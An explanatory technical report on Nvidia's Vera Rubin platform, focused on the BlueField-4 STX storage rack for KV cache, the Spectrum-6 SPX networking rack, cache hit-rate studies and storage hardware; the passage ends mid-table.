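# Nvidia's BlueField-4 STX storage racks and Spectrum-6 SPX networking racks in the Vera Rubin platform

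## What the two racks are and where they sit in the Vera Rubin system

Vera Rubin is the 2026 generation of data center hardware from Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do the arithmetic for most large AI models. It is named after two of its chips, the Vera CPU (a general-purpose processor) and the Rubin GPU. Nvidia designs the system as five types of rack, the tall cabinets that hold servers and switches. Three types run AI models or the programs those models call on. The other two are the BlueField-4 STX rack, which stores data, and the Spectrum-6 SPX rack, which moves it.

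Nvidia (2026) announced both racks on 16 March at GTC, its conference in San Jose, California. The STX rack's first job is to store the records that language models work from, which contain everything a model has read and written so far in a conversation. These records normally sit in the GPU's own memory, which is fast, expensive and small. The STX rack keeps them on flash drives that all the GPU racks can reach over the network. Nvidia claims this yields up to five times as many tokens per second as traditional storage. In a second announcement the same day, Nvidia (2026) described STX as a "modular reference architecture", meaning a design that storage companies use as the basis for their own products. The first rack based on this design includes CMX, Nvidia's platform for storing the conversation records.

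The SPX rack holds network switches, which pass data from one rack to another. Buyers can fit it with switches for Ethernet or for InfiniBand, a rival standard common in supercomputers. In the announcement, Nvidia said the rack handles east-west traffic, which runs among a data center's computing servers. In a longer technical account of the system, Nvidia said it also handles north-south traffic, which runs between those servers and users, storage or outside services.

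### The POD and its five rack types

Nvidia's model configuration is the Vera Rubin POD, a group of 40 racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs that work as one supercomputer. For Nvidia the unit of computing used to be a chip or a server; according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026), it is now the rack and increasingly the POD. Much of the design is for agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps and run other programs along the way. The five rack types divide the work like this:

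- **Vera Rubin NVL72** trains and runs the models. It joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs by NVLink, Nvidia's own short-range connection, so that they behave like one very large GPU.
- **Groq 3 LPX** speeds up the model's output with 256 language processing units (LPUs), chips with a little extremely fast memory. The startup Groq designed the chip; Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and built the rack around it.
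- **Vera CPU** runs the programs that agents use. One rack holds up to 256 CPUs and can keep more than 22,500 isolated software environments going at once.
- **BlueField-4 STX** stores conversation records for the whole POD.
- **Spectrum-6 SPX** connects the racks.

Nvidia doesn't say how many of the 40 racks are STX or SPX. Its other figures determine the count for only one of the five rack types. At 72 GPUs per rack, the POD's 1,152 GPUs fill 16 NVL72 racks. We can guess the number of LPX racks from the POD's scale-up bandwidth, the combined speed of the links that bind chips into one large processor, which Nvidia puts at 10 petabytes per second. The 16 NVL72 racks, at 260 terabytes per second each, supply about 4.2 petabytes per second. If LPX racks supply the rest at 640 terabytes per second each, there are nine or ten of them, which leaves 14 or 15 racks for CPU, STX and SPX together.

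That guess loosely fits the keynote advice of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who suggests adding Groq hardware to perhaps a quarter of a data center if much of its work is coding and other premium output (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026). Nothing comparable narrows down the last three types. Real installations will probably vary anyway. The STX design specifies how many drives, processors and switches a given cluster needs, according to *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A buyer with more GPUs or longer conversations would presumably want more storage.

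All five rack types share one mechanical design, called MGX, with the same power and cooling. The CPU and STX racks also contain their own Ethernet switches. These sit in the middle of the rack, connect to the trays above and below through copper cables at the back, and have sockets for optical links at the front. The SPX rack handles traffic between racks.

### One request, from prompt to tool call and back

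Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent why a program crashes. The prompt comes in from outside the data center, along with the agent's standing instructions and some source files. This is north-south traffic, and it enters a GPU server through a data processing unit (DPU), a processor on the network path that takes over networking, storage and security work from the server's main CPU. Each server in an NVL72 rack has one BlueField-4 DPU and eight SuperNICs (currently the ConnectX-9 model), which are Nvidia's network adapters for traffic between GPUs.

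According to Nvidia's August 2026 account of its networks, each server has two kinds of adapter. The DPU provides 800 gigabits per second for north-south traffic, and the other adapters provide 1.6 terabits per second for east-west traffic for each of the server's four GPUs. East-west traffic gets 6.4 of the total 7.2 terabits per second, which suggests that Nvidia expects most of the load there.

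Next the model reads the input. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's layers compute lists of numbers called keys and values for each token. When the model later processes a new token, it compares that token with the keys of all the earlier ones to find how much each one matters, then draws on their values in proportion. Engineers call this attention. An earlier token's keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the system can store them instead of recomputing them. These stored keys and values are the KV cache, the "conversation record" that the STX rack is designed to hold. Prefill is the phase that builds the cache from the input.

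A new KV cache starts out in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and scarce memory attached to the GPU. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of it, which the chip can read at 22 terabytes per second. Prefill for an entirely new conversation doesn't use the STX rack. But the agent's standing instructions are probably the same for thousands of users, and if an earlier conversation began with them, the system can fetch that part of the cache from flash instead of computing it again. Nvidia intends CMX for this kind of sharing between sessions and agents, and for resuming a single conversation.

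Then, in the decode phase, the model produces output one token at a time. Each new token requires reading the KV cache of all the tokens before it, so decode speed depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. The reverse is true of prefill, which processes many tokens at once and keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy.

In a POD with LPX racks, decode also depends on the network. Huang explained in the keynote that the Rubin GPUs perform the attention part of decode, while the Groq chips perform the feed-forward part, in which the model transforms each token without looking at the others. The two parts alternate from layer to layer. Data therefore has to cross an Ethernet link from GPU to LPU and back again many times for a single token, and a slow link would cancel the benefit of the faster chip. (Tom's Hardware assigns the whole of decode to the Groq chips. That is a simplification;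 both Huang and Nvidia's announcement describe a split.)

Partway through, the agent outputs a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format to run the crashing program's tests. Running tests is ordinary computing and needs a CPU. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, told journalists that GPUs rely on CPUs to "do the tool calling, SQL query and compilation of code", according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) argues that years of attention to GPUs had made this need easy to overlook. In the POD, the tests run in an isolated environment on a Vera CPU rack, and both the instruction and the result travel east-west. If the tool has to consult a website or a company database elsewhere, it also creates north-south traffic.

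While the tests run, the conversation's KV cache sits idle in HBM, taking up room that other users' requests could use. The operator's software can leave it there, delete it, or move it somewhere cheaper. Nvidia numbers these places by their distance from the GPU. G1 is HBM, G2 is the server's main memory, G3 is flash inside the server or close by, and G4 is the data center's general shared storage. In a technical article first published in January, Nvidia gave access times ranging from nanoseconds at G1 to milliseconds at G4, and placed the new flash tier between G3 and G4, as G3.5. This tier is shared, like G4, but it omits much of the copying and checking that ordinary storage systems do to protect permanent records.

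Two techniques move the cache to that tier. NVMe-oF is a standard protocol that lets a server use flash drives in another machine as if they were its own. RDMA, remote direct memory access, moves data between two machines' memories without passing it through their CPUs and operating systems. One BlueField-4 processor in the GPU server and another in front of the flash handle the transfer.

When the tests finish, their results join the conversation as new tokens. If the KV cache is gone, the GPUs must run prefill on the entire conversation again before the model can continue. If the cache is on flash, software such as Nvidia's Dynamo, which distributes this kind of work across GPUs, copies it back into G2 or G1 ahead of time, and prefill covers only the new tokens. Nvidia calls this early copying prestaging. The conversation can resume on a different server because every server in the POD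 can reach the same flash. If a drive fails, only time is lost, because the system can rebuild the cache from the text, so this storage doesn't need backup copies.

The agent then decodes again, calls another tool, and waits again. "One prompt can launch a thousand-step journey", Huang said at the end of May, when Nvidia (2026) announced that production shipments would begin in the autumn. The cache can leave HBM during each pause and return afterwards. A short question with a short answer may never use the STX rack, while a long agent run could use it hundreds of times, depending on how long the tools take and how full the GPU's memory is. The SPX rack has a steadier load, since prompts, tool calls and cache transfers can all involve traffic between racks.

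### The names

Nvidia has renamed parts of the storage system more than once. On 5 January, Nvidia (2026) launched it as the Inference Context Memory Storage Platform, or ICMS. ("Inference" means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.) In March, Nvidia renamed the platform CMX and introduced the name STX for the broader design beneath it. On its product page, Nvidia defines CMX as a "shared, pod-level context tier", which is similar to its earlier description of ICMS.

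| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| ICMS | The January 2026 name for Nvidia's shared flash storage for KV cache |
| CMX | The name for the same platform since March 2026 |
| STX | The reference architecture for storage systems, announced in March 2026, and the rack built to it; CMX is its first use |
| Vera BlueField-4 STX | A longer name for the STX rack, in use since May 2026 |
| Spectrum-6 | A switch chip that handles 102.4 terabits per second |
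| Spectrum-X | Nvidia's Ethernet networking platform, which includes switches with that chip |
| SPX | The rack of switches that joins the other racks |

Patel and colleagues dismiss CMX as "just another re-brand of storage servers attached to compute servers", with BlueField adapters in place of ConnectX adapters. As a description of the hardware this is hard to fault, since flash drives behind a network adapter are nothing new, but it leaves out the software. In March Nvidia also introduced DOCA Memos, a framework for processing KV cache on the BlueField-4. If the platform has an advantage over ordinary flash servers, some of it would have to come from this software.

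The name BlueField-4 can be confusing because it covers two products. The DPU in the GPU servers contains a previous-generation 64-core Grace CPU, while the storage processor in the STX rack contains a Vera CPU. Nvidia's datasheet for the NVL72 rack lists "BlueField-4 DPUs" and "BlueField-4 STX storage processors" separately. In January, however, Nvidia described its storage platform as using the Grace version, so the processor specifications published then do not apply to the rack it announced in March. Since May, Nvidia has included "Vera" in the name of the storage version, which distinguishes it from the DPU.

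The SPX rack has a similar but smaller problem. Nvidia calls it "Spectrum-6 SPX Ethernet" on the NVL72 product page, but buyers can order it with InfiniBand switches, which do not use the Spectrum-6 chip.

### Nvidia's five-part division of its networks

By August 2026 Nvidia had sorted its networking products under five headings, which it calls pillars:

- **Scale-up:** NVLink joins GPUs so that they act as a single accelerator.
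- **Scale-out:** Spectrum-X Ethernet or Quantum InfiniBand connects the servers within one data center.
- **Scale-across:** Spectrum-XGS Ethernet connects separate data centers.
- **Context memory:** CMX, built on STX, stores KV cache for shared use inside the data center.
- **Scale-in:** BlueField-4 processors, Nvidia's DOCA software and Spectrum-X Ethernet handle access to the servers from outside, along with security, data movement and day-to-day operation.

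In its first use, the STX rack belongs under context memory. The SPX rack mainly serves scale-out, but if it also carries north-south traffic, as described in Nvidia's technical account, it serves scale-in too. Spectrum-X Ethernet also links the GPU servers to the context memory. The headings sort traffic by purpose, so the same kind of switch can come under three of them.

Context memory is the only one of the five that stores data rather than connecting things. Under the older division of traffic into east-west and north-south, all storage traffic counted as north-south. Nvidia now treats KV cache separately from the training data, documents and model files that servers fetch through scale-in. Those files come from outside the computing system and have to last. The GPUs produce the KV cache, may need it back within seconds, and can recompute it if it is lost.

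## Why an agent's working memory outgrows the GPU

Every token that a model reads or writes adds the same amount to its KV cache. For a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the total is:

*KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens*

The 2 is there because the cache contains both keys and values. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The head dimension is the count of numbers in one head's key for one token. Early transformers kept a separate key and value for every head. Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value per token. Eight shared key-value sets with a head dimension of 128 are a common choice, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

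In a model with 126 layers, eight key-value heads of dimension 128 and one byte per value, each token adds 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 = 258,048 bytes to the key-value cache, so a million tokens need about 258 gigabytes. A single conversation of that length would fill nine tenths of a Rubin GPU's 288 gigabytes of HBM, leaving little room for the model's weights. At two bytes per value, it wouldn't fit. Even at one byte per value, the 20.7 terabytes of HBM in a whole NVL72 rack would hold only about 80 such conversations, with nothing left for the weights.

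Most conversations are much shorter than a million tokens. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed real use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found that the median model call reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier context. That much context takes up 31 gigabytes in the example model, and nine such contexts would nearly fill a GPU. Some real models need more memory per token. *Capture the lifecycle* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-4.7 needs 93 gigabytes for 258,000 tokens, or about 360 kilobytes per token.

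### How newer attention designs shrink the cache

Almost every factor in the formula is a design choice, and DeepSeek has reduced them over several model generations. One of its methods stores a single short list of values per token and layer, from which all the heads derive their keys and values, so the formula no longer needs the 2 or the number of heads. With 61 layers, 576 values per layer and one byte per value, each token takes up 61 × 576 = 35,136 bytes, and a million tokens take up 35 gigabytes, about a seventh of the first figure.

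Sparse attention cuts arithmetic and memory traffic by using only a limited number of earlier tokens for each new one. It doesn't by itself shrink the cache, because the next token may need a different selection, so the system has to keep them all. Hybrid attention does shrink the cache by mixing attention over the full history with less demanding kinds, such as a sliding window, which covers only the latest tokens and therefore stops growing.

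DeepSeek-V4 combines these ideas with compression along the length of the text. Some layers merge every four tokens into one cache entry and others merge every 128, while a window over the last 128 tokens preserves recent detail. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache for a million tokens at about 2% of what grouped-query attention needs with two bytes per value. That works out to roughly 5 gigabytes for the 61 layers of the larger V4 model.

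In September the lab went further with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with a public configuration. Of its 40 layers, 38 attend to the full history, but only four of them create a long-term cache, which the others reuse. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, of which 288 hold 512 four-bit values and their scaling factors, and 68 hold a search key that the model uses to select tokens. The cache therefore takes 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token, which matches the figure in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

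| Design | Cache per million tokens | Million-token contexts in 288 GB of HBM, ignoring weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention, 126 layers | 258 GB | 1 |
| One compressed list per layer, 61 layers | 35 GB | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model | about 5 GB | nearly 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 GB | more than 300 |

The capacity argument for a new storage tier is weak for an operator who serves only the last of these models. The median coding context of 119,000 tokens takes up about 106 megabytes instead of 31 gigabytes, so many idle conversations could stay in HBM or the server's main memory.

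Even so, DeepSeek still keeps the long-term part of the cache on flash, where it guarantees to hold it for at least 72 hours. It has moved only the short-lived sliding-window part into main memory. Smaller caches let the lab keep more conversations on the same drives. Other models may still need much larger caches, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the dimensions of their leading models, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for them. Compression probably delays the need for a shared flash tier at some operators and removes it at others, depending on which models they run and how long they want to keep caches.

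### Why agents keep returning to the same text

A system can reuse cached keys and values only for the part of a new input that matches the old one from the first token onward. In all but the lowest layers, a token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so changing a word near the start makes the cache unusable for everything after it. Agents' inputs usually match in this way because the program that runs the agent adds each tool result to the end of the history and sends the whole history back to the model. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median call added 875 new tokens to 119,000 old ones, and the model answered with 214.

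An agent makes many of these calls. For *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) collected Claude Code sessions from researchers in their own lab. At the median, tool results triggered 20 times as many model calls as users did. The median session lasted 36 minutes, and the longest ones ran over two and a half hours.

Reuse becomes a storage problem because the cache has to be kept while a session waits for a tool or a person. Zhu and colleagues measured a median wait of 0.3 seconds for tool calls and 1.4 minutes for human replies, and one human reply in ten took more than 20 minutes. In *The Storage View of KV Cache* (2026), Chen, Waddington and colleagues calculated that with 100 sessions open at once, paused sessions account for 27% to 96% of the cache that belongs to individual sessions, depending on the workload.

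Several agents working on one problem can share a cache if they start from the same instructions or inherit the same history, but often they do neither. Chen and colleagues ran 50 research tasks through Open Deep Research, a program in which a supervising agent delegates to several others. It averaged 39.5 model calls per task, yet only 20% of the cache was reusable, because each sub-agent built up its own short context. The number of agents is evidently a poor guide to how much cache they can share, although Nvidia advertises CMX for workloads with many agents.

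### Measured hit rates

The usual measure of reuse is the hit rate, the share of input whose keys and values the system can take from a cache. Published figures differ partly because researchers measure different things. Zhu and colleagues measured the hits that users actually got, using the token counts that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for 4,265 sessions by 43 developers from September 2025 to June 2026.

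Other researchers calculated what a cache could achieve in principle. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study by DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, recorded coding tasks that averaged 157 rounds, with a mean context of 32,700 tokens and 429 new tokens per round. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined chatbot and programming-interface (API) traffic at the cloud provider Alibaba from December 2024 and February 2025. Chen and colleagues compared 11 traces of many kinds.

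Fu and colleagues took 400 runs from each of two commercial coding agents and added runs of Codex on a benchmark. They calculated the best possible hit rate, then replayed all the runs on a small GPU cluster to see how close existing software came to it.

| Workload | Hit rate | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (Wu and colleagues) | 98.7% | Share of old text in an average round |
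| Claude Code and Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | 95.7% | Hits in actual service |
| Three coding agents (Fu and colleagues) | 82.8% | Best possible, average |
| The same three agents (Fu and colleagues) | 28.1% | Replay that deletes the least recently used data first |
| Public chat logs (Chen and colleagues) | 74% | Best possible |
| Alibaba chatbot (Wang and colleagues) | 62% | Best possible |
| Alibaba API (Wang and colleagues) | 54% | Best possible |
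| Open Deep Research (Chen and colleagues) | 20% | Best possible |

Poor cache management caused some of the drop in hit rate from 82.8% to 28.1%. Fu and colleagues found that data that could not be reused took up as much as 36% of the cache. In 71% to 95% of deletions, the system deleted data that would be used sooner than the data it was making room for. Better software could recover some of the lost hits without adding drives.

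Anthropic and OpenAI reached a 95.7% hit rate before Vera Rubin systems began shipping, so a rate that high evidently doesn't require CMX. The remaining misses clustered after human pauses. Calls that followed a tool result had a hit rate of 97.5%, against 84.4% for calls that followed a user's message. Misses began to appear after gaps of about five minutes, and after an hour almost nothing was left in the cache.

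Zhu and colleagues also estimated that keeping paused caches for an hour instead of a minute would raise the achievable hit rate from 85.4% to 98.6%, but the paused caches would grow from 0.74 to 5.07 times the size of the active ones. If active caches filled all 332 terabytes of HBM in a Vera Rubin POD, an hour of retention would need about 1.7 petabytes, which is consistent with Nvidia's promise of "petabytes of shared capacity" per pod. Five minutes of retention would give most of the benefit, with a hit rate of about 94% and paused caches 1.9 times the size of the active ones.

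Those last few points of hit rate matter more than they seem to, because one complete miss on a median context means processing as many tokens as 136 ordinary calls add. Whether they justify a new tier depends on the customers. In Alibaba's API traffic, 99% of cache blocks were no longer useful after 97 seconds, and a cache twice the size of HBM came close to the ideal hit rate. Wang and colleagues concluded that such services don't need an elaborate storage hierarchy. Their traces contain mostly one-off requests and predate much of the growth in agents, so the conclusion doesn't apply to long coding sessions. Plenty of commercial traffic may still resemble those traces, though.

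### When loading beats recomputing

Fetching an old cache makes sense only if it is quicker than building a new one:

*cache size ÷ bandwidth < prefill time*

The left side grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The right side has two parts. Each token has to pass through the model's weights, which takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter and also grows in proportion to length. But in full attention each token also looks back at every earlier one, and that work grows with the square of the length. Write *n* for the number of tokens, *b* for cache bytes per token, *B* for bandwidth, *F* for the server's arithmetic speed, and *p* and *a* for the two kinds of work. The condition is then *bn/B* < (*pn* + *an²*)/*F*. Dividing both sides by *n* gives:

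*b/B < (p + an)/F*

Length has disappeared from the left and remains on the right, so the longer the context, the more there is to gain from loading.

Suppose the 126-layer model has 400 billion parameters, all active, and 128 query heads. Then *p* is 800 billion operations and *a* is 2 × 126 × 128 × 128, about 4.1 million. Suppose also that a four-GPU server sustains 20 quadrillion operations per second (a round number) and reads stored caches at 100 gigabytes per second, the full speed of its BlueField-4 DPU.

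| Context | Cache | Loading | Recomputing | Advantage of loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | 0.03 s | 0.4 s | 16 times |
| 100,000 tokens | 26 GB | 0.26 s | 6.1 s | 24 times |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 258 GB | 2.6 s | 246 s | 95 times |

Loading would still take no longer than recomputing at about 6 gigabytes per second for the shortest context and 1 gigabyte per second for the longest. Ordinary storage can reach those speeds for a single request. Loading is also much faster for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the same server, a million tokens would take about 0.8 seconds to recompute, leaving out attention, and 0.009 seconds to load. Loading would be roughly 90 times faster at any context length because the model's sparse attention keeps the squared term small.

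Loading becomes a bottleneck when many requests do it at once. Wu and colleagues calculated that a system running DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, must fetch about 22 gigabytes of cache for each quadrillion operations it then performs on new tokens. At that ratio, the server in the example would need 440 gigabytes per second to keep its GPUs busy, but it has only 100. This is a worst case, in which every context comes from storage in every round, but it explains how GPUs can sit idle even though loading is faster than recomputing for each individual request.

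Sparse attention makes this imbalance worse unless the cache shrinks as well. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't use sparse attention, needs only about 5 gigabytes per quadrillion operations because its GPUs do more arithmetic for each new token. Hardware changes have also worsened the imbalance. Wu and colleagues found that the ratio of input and output speed to arithmetic speed fell by a factor of 14.4 between Nvidia's Ampere and Blackwell generations.

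### Nvidia's four tiers and the gap between them

In its January article, Nvidia assigned each storage tier a job and an approximate access time:

| Tier | Where | Access time | Intended contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | GPU memory (HBM) | nanoseconds | Cache in active use |
| G2 | The server's main memory | 10–100 nanoseconds | Cache on its way to or from the GPU |
| G3 | Flash in the server or rack | microseconds | Cache for reuse fairly soon |
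| G4 | Shared storage | milliseconds | Permanent files, history and results |

Nvidia argues for a tier between G3 and G4 because both have drawbacks. The first three tiers grow only as a buyer adds GPUs, and they fill up. *Improving Inference with NVIDIA’s ‘CMX’ Inference Context Memory Storage Platform*, an analyst's note from NAND Research, also points out that sharing one server's flash with another requires extra data movement. G4 is large and shared, but it spends time and power on protecting permanent records. CMX, as G3.5, is supposed to be shared like G4 but closer to G3 in speed. Nvidia gave no access time for CMX in January or in its June 2026 overview of the platform.

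Access time is probably the weaker half of this argument. If loading a context takes a quarter of a second, a delay of a few milliseconds at the start hardly matters. The delay would matter if the software fetched cache blocks one by one. The widely used serving program vLLM defaults to 16 tokens per block, so a median coding context has about 7,400 blocks. A one-millisecond delay for each would add more than seven seconds, about as long as the example server would take to recompute the whole context. Software that requests many blocks at once avoids most of this delay.

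According to NAND Research, conventional storage systems rely on their clients not all being active at once, but the servers in an inference cluster read and write context continuously. So a storage tier for KV cache has to deliver high bandwidth to all of them simultaneously.

Where to keep the cache also depends on the length of the pause. Reading a 31-gigabyte cache back at 100 gigabytes per second takes 0.3 seconds, which is the length of the median tool call. For quick tools, it makes more sense to leave the cache in HBM or main memory. Flash suits slow tools and, above all, long breaks by the user.

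### The cost of losing a cache

Nvidia doesn't keep backup copies in CMX because the GPUs can rebuild a lost cache from the text. It expects to save power by skipping the copies.

NAND Research accepts this only as long as rebuilding a lost cache takes fewer resources than protecting it would. That is clearly true for a single conversation. If 100,000 tokens are lost, the example server needs six seconds to rebuild them, and only if the user comes back, while keeping a second copy of every cache would double the flash needed and the data written to it.

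A large failure is more serious. One petabyte holds about 39,000 such contexts. If users returned to all of them at once, the 288 GPU servers of a POD would need roughly 14 minutes to rebuild them, with no time for other work. The actual rebuild time would be shorter, since much of what a cache contains is already useless. Chen and colleagues found that finished sessions made up 51% of the cache in one chat workload with a five-minute time limit. Compression makes each lost petabyte take longer to rebuild, because it represents more text. A petabyte of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cache represents over a trillion tokens, and rebuilding it would occupy the same POD for about 52 minutes.

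Deliberately deleting caches probably wastes more GPU time than broken drives do. In Zhu and colleagues' data, only 19% of the tokens that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems processed afresh were new. The models had already seen or written the rest. If the caches had survived every human pause, the developers' usage would have cost up to 12.8% less at list prices, or $35,242 instead of $40,431. In Fu and colleagues' replay, prefill took up 37.6% of all execution time under the standard deletion rule.

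So the argument justifies doing without backup copies, but not being careless about what to delete. Nvidia's January scheme makes an exception to the argument by listing the KV cache of inactive conversations that users may resume in later sessions among the contents of the durable G4 tier.

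## Inside the STX storage rack

The STX rack uses a design that Nvidia calls MGX ETL. A spine of copper cables connects its servers and switches, carrying Ethernet instead of the NVLink used in the GPU racks. Nvidia offers the same rack for Vera CPUs and for up to 256 Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers, so little about the rack itself is specific to storage.

### The copper spine and the switches

The spine consists of up to four cartridges of copper cable, which suppliers assemble and test in advance. Copper saves money and power because it needs no transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. But at 200 gigabits per second per lane, the signal fades within a metre or two, so the switches have to sit close to everything they connect. According to Patel and colleagues, the Vera CPU rack has 16 server trays above the switches and 16 below, which keeps the cables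 short and similar in length.

Each switch tray is one rack unit (about 44 millimetres) high and uses the Spectrum-6 chip, which has 512 lanes. The front has 32 OSFP cages, the sockets for optical transceivers. An OSFP transceiver normally uses eight lanes, so the cages take up 256 lanes and leave 256 for the copper spine. The Vera CPU rack has four of these trays, so each of its 256 CPUs can have one lane to every switch, for a total of 800 gigabits per second. Any two servers can reach each other through a single switch, and a broken switch reduces each CPU's bandwidth by a quarter.

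An STX rack needs far fewer lanes. Patel and colleagues count 64 ConnectX-9 network adapters in it. At four lanes each, these would use 256 lanes, as many as one switch tray has at the back. A single tray would provide enough bandwidth, but its failure would cut off the whole rack. Four trays would leave three quarters of their rear lanes idle. Nvidia doesn't state how many switch trays the STX rack has in its description of the POD.

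If the count of 64 adapters is right, the rack can send 6.4 terabytes per second. The POD's 288 GPU servers can each receive 100 gigabytes per second through their DPUs, or 28.8 terabytes per second in total. One STX rack could supply a little over a fifth of that.

### The storage servers

Nvidia leaves building the servers to other companies. In March the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta Cloud Technology (QCT) presented the QuantaPlex S26F-2U, which has a Vera CPU, a BlueField-4 processor and 24 drive bays, according to StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026). Technicians can swap drives from the front while the server is running. By June QCT had based its STX rack on another model, the QuantaGrid D66F-2U (QCT, 2026). The American company Supermicro also showed a 24-drive server in March.

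Patel and colleagues describe a rack with 16 boxes, each containing two BlueField-4 units. Both QCT models are two rack units high, so 16 of them would fill 32 units and leave space for switches and power supplies. With 24 drives in each box, the rack would hold 384 drives.

AIC, another Taiwanese manufacturer, has a different design. Its F2032-G6 is a JBOF ("just a bunch of flash"), a box of drives with only enough computing power to serve them over a network. It holds 32 drives in two rack units. AIC fits it with two or four BlueField-4 DPUs and advertises it for the Inference Context Memory Storage Platform, as CMX was called in January. ServeTheHome's *AIC Gets Flashy with 32 SSD Bay JBOF Server*, a report from the Computex trade show, notes that these DPUs have the older Grace CPU.

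Inside the AIC box, a Broadcom switch chip links the drives to the DPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's internal parts. The chip has 144 PCIe lanes, and ServeTheHome infers from the previous model that each drive gets two. The lane count supports this, because giving each of the 32 drives four lanes would use 128 and leave enough for only one of the four DPUs. Two lanes of the current PCIe generation carry about 16 gigabytes per second, so the drives could together supply about 500 gigabytes per second, more than the 400 the four DPUs can send. The narrow connections to the drives should therefore slow the box little or not at all.

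AIC divides the box into two nodes, each with its own power supply and up to two DPUs, and either node can keep the drives available if the other fails. This second path to the drives protects against losing the cache, without requiring a second copy of the data. The GPUs can recompute lost data, but a full box with 15.36-terabyte drives holds 492 terabytes, and rebuilding that much cache would take all the GPUs in the previous section's example POD about seven minutes.

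### Two processors with one name

When a GPU server fetches stored data, its BlueField-4 DPU sends the request as the initiator, and the STX storage processor answers it as the target. Both have ConnectX-9 networking, but they differ in CPU and memory.

| | BlueField-4 DPU | BlueField-4 STX storage processor |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Grace, 64 cores | Vera, 88 cores |
| Memory | up to 128 GB | replaceable modules; two per processor, according to Patel and colleagues |
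| Network | 800 Gb/s | ConnectX-9; two adapters per processor, according to Patel and colleagues |
| Location | GPU servers | storage servers |

In the DPU's June 2026 datasheet, Nvidia also lists up to 512 gigabytes of built-in flash and a programmable accelerator with 16 small cores that handles data passing through the chip. The DPU can present remote storage to its host server as a local drive and encrypt data before sending it to the flash. It connects to the host through 16 PCIe lanes, which carry about 128 gigabytes per second in each direction, somewhat more than the network side can deliver.

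The Vera CPU in the storage processor runs two threads on each core, 176 in total. Nvidia lists 164 megabytes of shared on-chip cache and up to 1.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Two ConnectX-9 adapters can together move 200 gigabytes per second in one direction. If every byte goes from the drives into memory and then out to the network, it crosses the memory connection twice, which uses 400 gigabytes per second, a third of the maximum. The margin could be smaller, because a storage processor with only two memory modules may not reach the full 1.2 terabytes per second.

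Nvidia justifies the larger CPU by citing the work that storage software does on data in transit. On a write, the software may compress and encrypt the data, calculate a checksum to detect errors, and add redundant data to protect against a failed drive. On a read, it reverses these steps. KV cache needs less of this processing than permanent files. AIC's use of the Grace version suggests that a context store can work without Vera. The stronger CPU makes more sense for the permanent storage that Nvidia also wants its partners to build on STX.

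Early accounts differ on which processor the storage servers contain. Some said the 24-drive servers shown in March had two 64-core BlueField-4s with 128 gigabytes of memory, which is the DPU's specification. Patel and colleagues instead describe two units that each combine a Vera CPU with two ConnectX-9 adapters.

There is strong evidence that the STX version of BlueField-4 uses a Vera CPU. In its March announcement, Nvidia described a "new, storage-optimized" BlueField-4 that combines a Vera CPU with ConnectX-9. Supermicro (2026) named the same parts for its server, and QCT includes Vera CPUs in its STX rack. Nvidia still lists the Vera-based storage processor separately from the DPU on its current product page. The number of network adapters is less certain. Patel and colleagues specify two per processor, but Nvidia and Supermicro don't give a number.

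These specifications are for announced products, and it is unclear whether any STX server has reached a customer. Supermicro called its March server a prototype and still had to test drives and adapt its partners' software. *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that deliveries of the Vera CPU had begun by 2 September, which removes one obstacle to volume production. The article does not mention storage servers, and it mistakenly places Vera in the GB300 rack, which uses Grace.

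### How much context memory each GPU gets

At the CES trade show in January, Jensen Huang gave Nvidia's most specific capacity figures. He described storage enclosures with four BlueField-4 processors and 150 terabytes of flash behind each processor, and said this would give every GPU an additional 16 terabytes of context memory.

Each enclosure holds 4 × 150 = 600 terabytes. At 16 terabytes per GPU, a POD with 1,152 GPUs needs 18,432 terabytes, or about 18.4 petabytes, which takes 31 enclosures. The 16 terabytes for each GPU is about 56 times the capacity of its HBM. It would hold about 520 median-length coding contexts for the 126-layer example model from the previous section.

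The products announced since then differ from Huang's enclosure. The table below uses two common drive sizes, 15.36 and 30.72 terabytes. The network speeds assume 100 gigabytes per second for each DPU in the first two rows, and for each of the four ConnectX-9 adapters that Patel and colleagues count in an STX server.

| Design | Drives | Capacity per box | Boxes for 18,432 TB | Combined network speed |
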